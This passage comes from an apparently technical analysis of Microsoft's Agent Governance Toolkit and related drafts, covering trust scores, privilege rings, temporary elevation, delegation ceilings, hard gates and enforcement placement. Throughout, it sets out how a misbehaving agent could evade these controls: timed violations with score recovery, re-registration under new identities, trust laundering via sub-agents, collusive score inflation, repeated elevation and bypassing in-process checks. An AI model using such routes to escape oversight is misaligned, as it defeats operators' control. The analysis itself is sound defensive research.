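A more patient attacker misbehaves occasionally and lets its score recover in between. In Microsoft's guide, an agent that stays compliant after a violation regains 10 points a day. It therefore recovers from a 17.5-point deduction in two days and from the full 50-point deduction in five, so it could break a rule every week indefinitely without permanently lowering its score.

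The Rust package's simple scorer is more lenient because it counts events instead of days. Five successes cancel one failure, so an agent that fails one time in six keeps a steady score, apart from decay. The agent can regain the points lost to a failure with a few seconds of trivial calls.

Anomalies have a longer-lasting effect. After 30 days without one, the behaviour part is reset to 500, and the guide mentions no way for it to return to 1000. If there is none, an agent that has triggered a quarantine can never again score above 875, which rules out the verified partner band. The reset presumably applies only when the behaviour part is below 500, since otherwise an agent at 800 after a single anomaly would lose 300 points for going a month without another. How well this works against an attacker who alternates between good and bad behaviour depends on whether the monitoring software recognises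 the bad episodes as anomalies, which a later section covers.

### Returning under a new identity

An agent with a ruined score can also come back under another name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large population repeatedly meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players know the history attached to a name, and anyone can take a new name for free.

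If established players treated newcomers well, a player could cheat, change names and be treated well again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers first accept poor treatment until they have a good record, because a cheat who changes names then has to go through that period again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium supports substantially more cooperation when players sometimes make mistakes. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, since nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. One alternative is an entry fee, which excludes some honest players who can't afford it. Another is to give each person one free identifier that cannot be replaced.

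This is why reputation systems start newcomers low. A punished agent should not be able to improve its position by registering again, but under the toolkit's guide it can. After a quarantine, a person can reinstate the agent at a score of 300, while a new registration starts at 450 without a sponsor or 600 with a verified one. At the recovery rate of 10 points a day, the reinstated agent needs 30 days to reach the 600 that a new agent with a verified sponsor gets immediately.

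Microsoft's official procedure includes a version of this. An agent whose score falls below 300 must undergo an investigation and then register again, which gives it the normal starting score for its origin. The worst agents may therefore return with twice the score of those that went through quarantine, although the investigation should stop some from returning.

How easy it is to create a new identity depends on who controls registration. Software can generate an identifier and a key in a moment. Microsoft's specification requires a sponsor's email address for every agent, but the format check only looks for an @ sign, and verifying the sponsor is optional. This probably matters little inside one company, where administrators approve each agent, but it matters more when agents from different organisations deal with one another and a stranger can register any number of agents.

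A company could easily make a new agent inherit the worst recent score among its sponsor's previous agents, because the specification's registry can already list all the agents that belong to one sponsor. The specification does not require this. It bars reactivating a revoked identity but puts no limit on creating a new one with the same sponsor.

### Borrowing trust from other agents

An agent with a poor score might also create a sub-agent with a better one. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists "trust laundering" among the threats to agents' identities. Under the calibration guide, a parent with a score of 350 can only create a sub-agent with a score of 245, which prevents the simplest version of the attack.

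The identity specification uses ceilings instead. A parent can set a maximum score for its sub-agent, and that sub-agent cannot give its own sub-agents a higher maximum. Microsoft writes that this prevents an attacker from obtaining a sub-agent with a higher score than its parent. But the ceiling is optional, and it limits the sub-agent to the parent's ceiling, which may be well above the parent's current score. If nobody has set a ceiling, a parent with a score of 350 could apparently create a sub-agent with the default score of 500.

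Impersonating another agent is harder because agents check identity when they first meet. One sends a random number, and the other signs it with its private key. The first agent then checks the signature against the registered public key and takes the other agent's score from the registry, ignoring any score that agent reports for itself. The coordination specification also lets agents endorse one another, but the endorsements are unsigned for now, and Microsoft advises treating them as information rather than proof.

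An attacker who controls two agents could still inflate their scores by having them exchange handshakes or pass small tasks back and forth, because successful dealings with other agents raise the collaboration part of the score. In the specification, that part makes up only 15 per cent of the total. The Rust version takes a plain average, so collaboration could determine the entire score if the host program has recorded nothing else.

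The specification also penalises agents that have worked with an offender. Their penalty depends on the severity of the offence and on how often they have interacted with the offender, counting at most 100 interactions. In the *agentmesh 3.7.0* code, the offender loses 100 points for the most serious offence and a frequent partner loses 30. This makes collusion riskier, but it also lets an attacker harm an innocent agent by interacting with it a hundred times and then misbehaving on purpose.

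### Separating identity from behaviour

The *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, or AGTP-TRUST (Hood, 2026), takes a different approach to identity. It describes how agents that use AGTP, a proposed protocol for communication between agents, should present evidence of their trustworthiness. The version of 30 October 2026 is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one.

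The draft gives every agent an identity tier and a separate score. Tier 1 is for agents with a verified identity, for instance because the operator has proved control of an internet domain or entered the agent's founding record in a public log that others can check. In tier 2, an organisation merely asserts that the agent belongs to it, and the agent's identity document must carry a warning. Tier 3 is for experiments and may not be used in production. The score measures conduct on a scale from 0 to 1, so a tier 1 agent that behaves badly may score 0.30, while a tier 2 agent may score 0.85.

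In the calibration guide's formula, by contrast, identity is worth 15 per cent of a single number. An agent with expired credentials and an unverified sponsor loses only 45 points, so with full marks elsewhere it would score 955 and count as a verified partner. Hood's draft doesn't let a high score make up for unproven identity. A tier 2 agent may only make certain queries, whatever its score, unless it obtains a certificate that proves its identity. The draft also advises against simple averages within the score, because a low value for something essential should drag down the whole.

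The separation is incomplete because one suggested input to the score, "provenance", includes how the agent's identity was verified. An issuer that used provenance would count identity twice.

AGTP-TRUST also requires a time stamp and a digital signature on every score. Hood recommends accepting a score up to 24 hours old for reading, five minutes old for changing an outside system and 30 seconds old for making a payment. These limits help when an agent's conduct has recently worsened and the issuer has noticed. They would not help the shop if its agent had just read a hostile log entry, because even a score computed a second ago would describe the agent's conduct before it read the entry.

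New agents start with a score between 0.40 and 0.60, so an agent that has fallen to 0.20 could raise its score by registering again as a new agent. Verification makes this harder, but a domain's owner could presumably register another agent under the same domain.

Hood leaves the formula to whoever issues the score, and compares issuers to credit bureaus, which compete using proprietary methods. Two issuers may legitimately give the same agent different scores. The draft recommends that issuers publish their methods and give no weight to what an agent asserts about itself. It does not specify what a given score should permit an agent to do.

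## How a trust score becomes a ring, and when fixed conditions do better

Microsoft's specification for rings uses two cut-offs to turn a trust score into a ring. The toolkit first converts the score to an "effective score" between 0 and 1, and then applies three rules in order:

1. An agent with an effective score above 0.95 gets ring 1, provided there is also consensus.
2. An agent with an effective score above 0.60 gets ring 2.
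3. Any other agent gets ring 3.

No score is high enough for ring 0. An agent at 0.97 gets ring 1 with consensus and ring 2 without it. Microsoft does not define consensus, and the rule treats it as a yes-or-no input, so each team has to decide whose agreement counts.

The specification gives no formula for the conversion either. It mentions only that the effective score combines reputation with "environmental factors". The simplest assumption is that the toolkit divides the trust score by 1000, so 750 becomes 0.75.

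On that assumption, a new agent with a verified sponsor is exactly at the lower cut-off, because the calibration guide starts it at 600. The specification requires a score above 0.60 for ring 2, so it puts the agent in ring 3. Microsoft's tutorial, *Execution Sandboxing*, requires 0.60 or more, so it puts the agent in ring 2. The online shop's operations agent could therefore edit configuration files on its first day under the tutorial but not under the specification.

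By default, the specification requires an effective score of at least 0.60 to join a session, the workspace that several agents share. Any agent above 0.60 gets ring 2, so ring 3 would be nearly empty, containing only agents at exactly 0.60 and agents whose scores fell after they joined. A team that wants newcomers to start with read-only work has to lower the minimum.

Microsoft's calibration guide instead suggests a separate minimum score for each kind of action. Its most cautious settings let an agent send email at 700 and deploy software at 800. Under the rings, both actions usually count as irreversible and require a score above 950 and consensus. The guide's settings also allow agents to perform administrative operations at 950, while the rings forbid them for every agent.

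### Losing a ring

Microsoft argued for rings over fixed roles partly because a role does not change when trust decays. To decide whether to demote an agent, the toolkit can compare the ring its current score qualifies it for with the ring it has. The specification recommends demotion when the score falls below the current ring's threshold, but does not require it.

Microsoft's documentation for the hypervisor package uses the same two trust-score thresholds for promotion and demotion. For example, an agent enters ring 2 when its score rises above 0.60 and leaves when it drops below 0.60. An agent whose score stays close to a threshold can therefore switch repeatedly between rings.

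Suppose the shop's agent has 610 points under the toolkit's simple scorer, which adds 10 for a success and subtracts 50 for a failure. One failed call takes it to 560 and into ring 3. Four successes bring it to exactly 600, still ring 3, and a fifth puts it back in ring 2. If it fails one call in six, it changes rings twice in every six calls. It might lose write access after editing two of three related configuration files, which could leave the checkout page worse than before. The toolkit also recreates the agent's rate-limit allowance whenever its ring changes, so each change may give it a fresh burst of calls.

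Thermostats avoid the same problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. The toolkit could promote an agent above 0.65 and demote it below 0.55. In the example, the score moves between 560 and 610, so the agent would keep whichever ring it had. The gap between the two thresholds needs to be wider than the score's ordinary swing, which is 50 points here.

The drawback is that an agent at 0.58 could be in either ring, depending on its history, and a worsening agent keeps its permissions a little longer. A serious violation should therefore cause immediate demotion, whatever the score. The hypervisor documentation includes such a rule, under which an agent that the toolkit catches trying to act above its ring is demoted immediately.

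Another remedy is to demote an agent immediately but make it wait before promotion. The calibration guide sets a seven-day wait, but only for promotion between its own bands. The ring cut-offs of 600 and 950 each fall inside a band, so an agent can move up a ring without triggering the wait.

### Temporary elevation

An agent sometimes needs a permission for only one job. Elevation moves it to a more privileged ring for a limited time, much like `sudo` on Unix. The request specifies the agent, the session, the current and target rings, the duration and a reason.

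Elevation to ring 2 requires a trust score of at least 0.50. Elevation to ring 1 requires a score of at least 0.85 and an attestation from a sponsor. An elevation lasts five minutes by default, and the toolkit shortens any request for more than an hour to one hour. It refuses requests for ring 0, requests without a trust score, and requests from an agent that already has an active elevation in the same session.

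The shop's agent, in ring 2 with a score of 870, could request ring 1 to delete old backups. If its sponsor attests to the request, the agent gets ring 1 for five minutes. During that time it can also email every customer, because the elevation covers the whole ring, not just the action it gave as its reason. An approval to delete one list of files once would be much narrower.

The specification leaves some checks to the implementer. It requires an attestation for ring 1 but has no rule for verifying it. The request also includes the agent's trust score, but the specification doesn't require the toolkit to check that score against the registry. Expiry depends on the software regularly calling a function that checks for expired elevations, so an elevation may outlast its time limit if the calls are infrequent.

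The toolkit refuses a second elevation while the first is active, but the specification sets no waiting period or daily maximum. An agent could request ring 2 for an hour, let the elevation lapse and ask again, 24 times a day. It needs no attestation for this, and the standard starting score of 500 already meets the 0.50 requirement. In a session that admits such agents, the effective threshold for ring 2 is therefore 0.50. This also weakens demotion, since an agent that drops from 620 to 550 loses ring 2 but can immediately request it again.

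Repeated elevation to ring 1 is harder because each request needs an attestation, although a busy sponsor may start approving requests without much thought. A daily cap on total elevated time would help with both rings.

An agent can also get around the thresholds if another agent vouches for it. In an example from the hypervisor documentation, an agent with a score of 0.92 vouches for one with 0.45, which then gains access to ring 2. If the second agent breaks a rule, both lose reputation. This discourages careless vouching, but only if the first agent's score matters to it or its operator.

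Early users could not try any of this. The tutorial and the hypervisor documentation both say that the public preview denies every elevation request and that the feature belongs to an enterprise edition. The specification of 17 May lists that reason for denial as "reserved for future use", which suggests but doesn't prove that Microsoft had dropped the restriction.

### Several thresholds for ring 1

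The specification gives three scores for ring 1: 0.95 for ordinary assignment, 0.85 for elevation, and 0.70 for what it calls "ring enforcer" access. A lower score for elevation makes sense, because elevation is short and needs a sponsor. The purpose of the third score is unclear. It might be a minimum that an agent in ring 1 has to keep, so that an elevated agent whose score fell to 0.65 would lose access before its time ran out. But the specification's access check compares only the two ring numbers and must grant access if they are in the right order, so it has no place for a score test.

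People who build on the toolkit have chosen still other values. According to its documentation, the command-line tool fuseraft gives ring 1 to agents that score at least 0.80, without requiring consensus. A developer sets each agent's score in a configuration file, where it defaults to 0.7, so the rings are closer to fixed roles than to something an agent earns. A Japanese guide for .NET developers, Zenn's *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, gives ring 0 to any agent with 900 points or more, which the specification forbids.

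| Rule | Score for ring 1 | Score for ring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, assignment | Above 0.95, with consensus | Above 0.60 |
| Microsoft, elevation | 0.85, with attestation | 0.50 |
| Microsoft, "ring enforcer" | 0.70 | None |
| fuseraft | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Zenn | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The last two rules let an agent with a score of 0.82 delete backups, but Microsoft's assignment rule does not. None of these sources offers evidence for its numbers, such as a comparison of failure rates above and below a cut-off.

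### When good marks outweigh a bad one

An agent with zero for compliance and full marks elsewhere still scores 650 under the calibration guide. If the toolkit divides by 1000, that is 0.65, enough for ring 2. In Microsoft's identity specification, policy compliance counts for only a quarter of the score, so the same agent scores 750.

Just 20 violations in the last 1,000 actions reduce compliance to zero. The shop's agent might try to open the file with the payment key 20 times in a week, fail every time, and do its other 980 jobs well. Policy checks would still deny it the key, but ring 2 would let it keep editing the shop's configuration, which many managers would not want given its record.

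Microsoft's guide addresses this with a kill switch, which suspends an agent at once, whatever its score, when the monitoring software detects an anomaly. A person then has to reinstate the agent. But the agent in the example has full marks for behaviour, so the software has detected no anomaly. The kill switch would protect the shop only if the software recognised 20 attempts on one file as unusual.

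Ring 1 leaves much less room for high scores to offset a low one. An agent with full marks elsewhere still needs more than 857 for compliance to get above 950. Identity has a smaller weight, so an agent with expired credentials could still pass the cut-off. The toolkit would probably stop it anyway, because a separate check rejects expired credentials regardless of the score.

The credential check is a hard gate, a condition that must hold before an action, whatever the agent's trust score. Before an agent deletes backups, the shop might require that a tested second copy exists, that every file on the list is more than thirty days old, and that a person has approved that exact list. Even an agent with a score of 990 would have to meet all three conditions, and the shop could see from each refusal which one had failed.

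### Zabolotnii's comparison of scores and gates

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a set of such gates for high-risk agents and compares them with a weighted score. Each gate can return pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if every applicable gate returns a pass. Under Microsoft's identity specification, the toolkit instead uses a default score of 500 when it cannot find an agent's trust score, so an agent with a true score of 200 could briefly qualify for elevation to ring 2.

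The main experiment concerned coding agents that propose changes to files. Zabolotnii constructed 174 cases, half with a planted fault and half harmless controls of the same type. In 63 of the 87 faulty cases, the correct response was to block the change, for instance because it contained a disguised password or used a link to write outside the permitted folder. In the other 24, the change quietly disabled tests, and the correct response was to send it for human review.

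Three detectors looked for forbidden paths, secrets and tampering with tests. The gate rule stopped the change if any detector raised an alarm. The score rule gave the alarms weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and stopped the change only if the weights of the alarms raised added up to at least 0.6. The weights and threshold come from an introductory example in the documentation of a vendor other than Microsoft. A third method checked only the stated file path and the format of the change.

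| Method | Block-required cases admitted (of 63) | Review-required cases admitted (of 24) | Harmless cases refused (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score, published weights | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, tuned afterwards | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Path and format only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The score rule did badly at the published weights because no single alarm can reach 0.6. It caught only seven faults, all in cases where a renamed test file set off two detectors at once, for a total of 0.70.

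The gates' zeros are less impressive than they look because they come from retesting the system on the cases that had exposed its faults. In the first run, the gates admitted seven of the 24 review cases. Zabolotnii then improved the test detector and ran the same cases again. The tuned score had a similar advantage, since Zabolotnii picked its weights and threshold after seeing the results. With a threshold of 0.05, it made the same decision as the gates in every case, including both mistaken refusals.

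Zabolotnii proves exactly when the two rules agree. Let each detector return 0 or 1, let wᵢ be the positive weight of detector i, and suppose the score rule refuses an action when the weighted sum reaches a positive threshold τ. If each detector fires alone in at least one case, the rules agree on every case if and only if

τ ≤ the smallest wᵢ.

If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any single alarm causes a refusal, as it does with the gates. If the threshold is higher than a detector's weight, the score rule allows a case where only that detector fires, while the gates refuse it. With the published weights, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or lower to match the gates.

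The same arithmetic applies to Microsoft's rings if each part of the trust score is either perfect or zero. The guide weights the parts at 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. Ring 2 requires a score above 0.60, so an agent must lose less than 0.40. It can fail any one part completely and stay in ring 2, but failing any two excludes it. For ring 1 the agent must lose less than 0.05, so failing any part completely excludes it. Real marks can fall between perfect and zero, and a half-failed part can still go unnoticed, but the calculation shows that the averaging problem mainly affects ring 2.

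#### The blind test

Zabolotnii also had OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, write 124 new cases without seeing the gates' code, the earlier cases or any results. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 faulty cases and refused one of the 45 harmless ones. The tuned score admitted the same 35 faulty cases, and the score with the published weights admitted 78.

Of the 35, 16 were real misses, or 26 per cent of the 62 faults within the detectors' stated scope (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 38). They included passwords split across several lines and settings that silently stopped whole groups of tests from running. Of the other 19, two resulted from a flaw in the test setup, 11 contained dummy passwords that the detector ignores on purpose, and six weakened tests in a way the detector was never meant to catch.

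If no alarm goes off, no method of combining alarms will help. The blind test is probably the most useful part of the study for someone setting up hard gates, because it suggests that a team testing gates on its own examples will badly overestimate how well they work.

#### Gates that remember

Some conditions depend on what has changed since an earlier check. If a manager approves the deletion of twelve backups and the agent then adds a thirteenth to the list, the approval should no longer count. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences of this kind. A version that tracked changes to the evidence and rules gave the intended answer in all 18, while one that checked only the current state of each gate did so in 12.

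In a further test with 72 proposed actions, the full system and a separately written program both matched the labels that two AI judges had independently assigned to every action. The separate program followed the same policy and also kept track of earlier steps. The result supports keeping a record of approvals and evidence but gives no reason to prefer Zabolotnii's design.

#### What constructed cases can show

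One constructed case, a disguised password that passes the score rule, is enough to prove that the rule admits such passwords, and the proof shows why. The figure of 56 out of 63 does not show how often the rule would fail against real attacks, because most of the constructed cases set off only one detector at a time, which is the situation a score handles worst. If real attacks usually set off the path detector and one other, the same score would catch them. Zabolotnii makes no claim about how often either rule fails in practice, and outsiders cannot rerun the main experiment because the code for the gates is private.

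The detectors also gave only yes-or-no answers. When detectors are noisy, gates stop many harmless actions. Suppose five independent detectors each raise a false alarm on 2 per cent of harmless actions. If any alarm stops the action, the system refuses 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, of harmless actions. Requiring two alarms reduces that to about 0.4 per cent, but lets through every fault that only one detector catches. Hard gates work best for conditions that software can check reliably, such as whether a credential has expired or a second copy exists.

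A score handles weak or gradual signals better than fixed conditions do, provided the score has limited power. Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust* describes the vendor's own system, in which trust by default shifts an action's overall score by at most 10 per cent in either direction. In borderline cases, trust above 0.7 can tip the decision towards approval, and trust below 0.4 sends it to a person. The system also considers the trend, so it treats an agent that has declined to 0.60 over a long period more cautiously than one that is stable at 0.55.

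### Permissions that can only narrow

Gates are one application of the broader principle that additional information about an action may remove permissions but never add them. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar et al., 2026) turns this principle into mathematical rules for combining policies. Each policy specifies a strictness level, the permitted tools, a range of data and memory, a budget, whether human approval is required, which records to keep, and rules for saving usable results before the budget runs out.

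When two policies apply, the combined policy takes the stricter level, the tools and data that both permit, and the smaller budget. It requires approval if either policy does, and it keeps every record that either requires. Suppose the shop's general policy permits reading logs, editing configuration and sending email, with a budget of $10. The operations team's policy permits reading logs, editing configuration and deleting backups, with a budget of $4 and human approval. Together they permit only reading logs and editing configuration, with a budget of $4 and human approval.

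Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combination is never looser than either policy, and that no looser policy would satisfy both. The order in which the policies are combined makes no difference. A team can therefore add a policy without cancelling a restriction somewhere else. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* include a similar rule for the toolkit, under which a lower-level policy cannot remove a prohibition it inherits.

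Their system still uses risk scores, but only to rank actions that have passed every hard check or to exclude the riskiest of them. A score can never permit an action that failed a check. Microsoft's rings break this principle, because a rising trust score gives an agent new permissions. A team could keep most of the benefit of rings by having a person set the highest ring each agent's job requires and letting the score only lower the agent from there. An agent that reads logs would then stay in ring 3 however well it behaved. This would make more work for administrators, which Microsoft wanted to avoid.

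The proofs cover only how policies combine. If someone has registered a tool that deletes files as read-only, the system will follow its rules correctly and still reach a wrong answer. Tripathi and colleagues split the chance of allowing an unsafe action into the chance that the system has the facts wrong and the chance that it decides wrongly when the facts are right. Their mathematics addresses only the second. In their evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8 per cent of events that violated policy, and agents completed 86.9 per cent of tasks.

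#### Agents that create other agents

Narrowing matters most in delegation, because an agent could otherwise escape its limits by creating a less restricted helper. Under Tripathi and colleagues' rules, a helper gets only the tools that both it and its parent may use, and it inherits any requirement for human approval. Budgets need an extra rule, because if a parent with $4 left creates three helpers and each may spend up to the parent's remaining budget, together they could spend $12. The parent therefore has to reserve a share for each helper, and the shares plus whatever it keeps cannot exceed $4. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, applies the same narrowing to chains of agents and adds cryptographic proof at each step.

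In Microsoft's toolkit, a parent agent can delegate only capabilities that it has, and it must name each one instead of granting everything with a wildcard. A parent's trust score, however, did not originally limit its sub-agent's. According to Microsoft's *Trust ceiling propagation for delegated agents* (2026), a new sub-agent started at 500 and could rise to 1000, even if its parent had only 300. In May 2026 Microsoft added an optional ceiling on a sub-agent's score, which the toolkit applies at every update.

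The ceiling on a sub-agent's score can limit which rings it reaches. In Microsoft's example, a sub-agent with a ceiling of 600 earns a score of 800, and the toolkit reduces it to 600. Ring 2 requires a score above 0.60, which is 600 on this scale, so the sub-agent can never leave ring 3 through its score. Under the calibration guide, a sub-agent starts with 70 per cent of its parent's score, so the parent needs at least 858 for the sub-agent to start in ring 2.

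Even if no one sets a ceiling, the specification for rings forbids a sub-agent's ring from being more privileged than its parent's effective ring. But the effective ring includes any temporary elevation. If the toolkit compares the two rings only when the parent delegates, a parent elevated to ring 1 for five minutes could create a sub-agent that stays in ring 1 after the parent returns to ring 2. The toolkit could prevent this by checking the sub-agent's ring again whenever the parent's ring changes.

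## Where the ring check runs and how much it protects

A ring check can only stop actions that pass through it. The Multics processor enforced its rings at every memory reference, but an agent's ring check is ordinary code that other code has to call. Imran Siddique, who created the Microsoft toolkit, describes the checks in *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) as middleware that the agent's framework runs before each tool call. They run in the same process as the agent, with "no sidecars, no proxies".

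An operating system grants permissions to a whole process, so the toolkit's rules share memory and permissions with the agent's host program and any tool that runs in the same process. Multics hardware could stop a program in ring 4 from altering code in ring 1, but no such barrier protects the toolkit's rules from a faulty or malicious tool in that process.

Suppose the online shop gives its operations agent a tool that runs maintenance scripts. The library can check the script's name and arguments and refuse the call. If it allows the call, the script opens files and network connections through the operating system, and the library doesn't check those operations. A ring's limits on files and the network restrict the script only if something outside the library also enforces them.

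### Every access must pass the check

In 1975, three years after their paper on the Multics rings, Saltzer and Schroeder published a list of principles for secure design. One is complete mediation, which Hegelich and colleagues quote as "[e]very access to every object must be checked for authority". Another is that access should be refused unless it is explicitly permitted. A third is to keep the mechanism small and simple, because mistakes that allow unwanted access do not show up in normal use. This is a real danger with agents, since the shop would soon notice a check that refuses legitimate work but might take months to notice one that never runs.

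Whether a library achieves complete mediation depends on what counts as an access. It may check every tool call and still miss most of the files those tools open. Hegelich and colleagues argue that many serious attacks on coding agents are old operating-system problems that occur below the level of tool calls. They want checks at the points where the system resolves a file path, starts a process or opens a connection. A check on a file's name can also be out of date by the time a program opens the file.

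*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends the principle to the agent's whole loop, with seven checkpoints from the first plan to the audit record. A single component makes each decision, using the agent's history and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. Controls on the network, identities, machines and data then enforce the decision. The decision code took a few microseconds per decision, but the full design has not yet been benchmarked with live agents.

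### Five places for a check

The table lists five places where a team can put a rule about an agent's actions, ordered from easiest to hardest to bypass.

| Place | What it can take into account | What it misses | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Anything in the model's input | The model may not follow it | Almost none |
| Library in the agent's process | The tool, its arguments, the agent's ring, and any history the host program supplies | What programs do once they start, and agents that do not load the library | Usually under 0.1 ms |
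| Gateway or sidecar | Calls from every agent that connects through it | Local files and commands, and direct connections | Roughly 1 to 10 ms |
| Container or operating system | Files, processes and connections, whichever program uses them | The purpose of an action | About 0.3 ms per step in one test |
| Permissions in the target system | Every request to that system | The agent's reasons, and everything outside that system | Normally none, since the system checks requests anyway |

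An instruction in the prompt can express wishes that are hard to turn into a rule, such as not alarming customers, so it is worth having even though nothing enforces it. Some teams try to keep this flexibility by asking a second model to judge each action. Hegelich and colleagues tested a small local model in that role. It blocked every attack but also refused 118 of 120 harmless calls, and its median decision took 142.3 ms. Their fixed rules took 0.0315 ms and refused no harmless calls. A larger model would probably judge better, so these results apply mainly to small judges.

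A gateway is a separate server through which agents send their tool calls, and a sidecar is a companion program that runs beside one agent and does the same job. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* says that most companies run several kinds of agent, and that a library inside one of them has no control over the others. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* adds that writing rules in code does not guarantee that every agent's process loads them. Both companies sell controls that sit outside the agent, but they are right about this. If the shop buys a customer-service agent from a supplier, the shop's own Python library will not check that agent's calls.

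A gateway can also keep the shop's passwords and keys and attach them only to requests it has approved, so the agent never holds them. Network rules must block the agent's direct route to the mail server, though, or the agent can bypass the gateway. The gateway also has less information than the library about the agent's earlier steps, unless the host program sends it. Teams can also deploy the Microsoft toolkit outside the agent, as a sidecar on Microsoft's cloud, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*.

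A container is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits a program's files, processes and network connections. The shop could run its agent in a container that can reach the log folder but not the backup store. A maintenance script then could not delete backups, even if someone had wrongly registered it as read-only. But if the container permits connections to the mail server, it permits them whether the agent is sending an order confirmation or a stolen customer list. The delay in the table comes from Hegelich and colleagues, whose checks took 0.267 ms per step, including the operating-system guards.

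Permissions in the target system are the hardest to get around because they don't depend on any software on the agent's side. If the agent's account on the backup store can add and read backups but not delete them, a deletion fails even when the library and the gateway have both let it through. *Mute Agent v2.0*, a document about a related design, includes an example. In 30 simulated tasks on a company's servers, the comparison agent attempted eight operations it didn't have permission for, and the target system refused them. The document counts all eight as safety violations, and such attempts are useful warnings, but the permissions prevented the harm.

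These permissions belong to an account, so the store cannot distinguish between three agents that share one. It also has no information about why an agent that is allowed to delete backups is deleting them. In 1988 Norm Hardy called this problem the confused deputy, in which a program acts for two parties and cannot keep their authority separate. A check inside the host program has a better chance of catching it, because the host has access to what the agent has just read. So even if the shop limits the damage by giving the agent a narrow account, it has good reason to keep the library, which can refuse some of what the account allows.

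### Limits that Microsoft documents

Microsoft describes the toolkit as application middleware that does not isolate programs through the operating system or the hardware. For production use, Microsoft recommends adding containers, network rules and access management to catch attempts to escape. In an introductory page, mosiddi goes further, calling actions the toolkit denies "structurally impossible". That is fair for a tool call that reaches the check, but a program may be able to achieve the same effect without making that call.

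The toolkit allows every action when a developer has loaded no policies, which also breaks Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system should refuse access by default. The dashboard still shows such an agent as "governed". A strict mode requires an explicit rule for every permitted action, and the `agt audit` command lists the loaded policies. The shop should use both and also try a forbidden action in a test environment to confirm that the toolkit refuses it.

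A rule can also fail to apply because agent identifiers have different prefixes. The toolkit's Python and .NET versions use `did:mesh`, while the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions use `did:agentmesh`. If a prohibition matches only the first prefix, the default setting would leave agents with the second free to act. Microsoft planned to standardise the prefix in version 4.0.

Credentials are a bigger problem for rings. The toolkit does not track an agent's keys and tokens or revoke them when a task ends. In Microsoft's example, an agent receives a token for sending email, finishes that task and moves to one that does not need email. The token still works, so an attacker who takes over the agent during the second task can use it.

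This weakens demotion too. If the shop's agent falls from ring 2 to ring 3, the toolkit blocks its edits to configuration files. But the password for the configuration store remains valid, so any code that can use it without passing the ring check keeps the old access. Microsoft suggests using short-lived credentials from an outside secret manager. A team could also have the secret manager issue credentials based on the agent's current ring, so that a demotion would take effect in the target system as soon as the old credentials expired.

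The check also does not cover streaming data. The toolkit can refuse an agent's request to subscribe to a stream, such as a live price feed, but it does not inspect the messages that arrive after it approves the subscription. A feed stays approved even if it becomes stale or someone tampers with it.

### How much delay the checks add

Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) timed the toolkit on a Windows 11 computer with an Intel Core i7 processor. Most tests ran 1,000 times after a warm-up. Checking an action against its required ring took a median of 0.0013 ms. A full set of checks (policy rules, a trust check, the ring check and an entry in a tamper-evident log) added 0.069 ms, about two-thirds of it from the log.

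At launch Microsoft advertised a delay below 0.1 ms for 99 per cent of policy decisions, and the benchmark supports this for the policy engine alone. With all checks running, the slowest 1 per cent of actions took 0.416 ms or more. The difference hardly matters in practice, since Microsoft estimates that a typical language model call takes 200 to 2,000 ms. The benchmark ran in a single process with no network or disk access. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* advises teams to measure the delay in their own systems.

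Exchanges between agents take longer, because each agent has to verify who sent a message. Microsoft gives these components:

| Step | Delay | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a signature | 1 to 3 ms | Every message |
| Looking up a trust score | Under 1 ms | Every message |
| Network round trip | 1 to 10 ms | Agents on different machines |
| Handshake | 10 to 50 ms | First message between two agents |

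Later messages between machines should therefore take roughly 2 to 14 ms, and a first message should take longer. Microsoft's overall estimate is 5 to 50 ms per governed exchange. Even at 50 ms, forty exchanges would add only two seconds to a task.

Microsoft publishes no separate timing for a gateway, but the same network figure is a reasonable guide to the delay one adds. A 10 ms hop is 5 per cent of the fastest typical model call and 0.5 per cent of the slowest. For an agent that waits on a language model at every step, speed is a poor reason to keep all the checks inside its own process.

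### The test of prompts against fixed rules

Microsoft's best-known evidence for checks outside the model is a test in which prompt instructions alone failed 26.67 per cent of the time. An April 2026 Microsoft article describes it as an internal evaluation with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones. The prompts cover risks from a list for AI agents by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The article gives no result for the toolkit, but mosiddi reports a violation rate of 0.00 per cent. At first mosiddi credited this to "kernel-level enforcement", but later changed the wording to "application-layer enforcement", which is more accurate.

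Microsoft's *Benchmark*, in the toolkit's code repository, describes a test with the same counts and the same rate. Its prompts fall into four groups of 15:

- direct requests for something harmful, such as deleting a database table;
- attempts to override the agent's instructions;
- false claims of authority or urgency;
- legitimate requests to read data.

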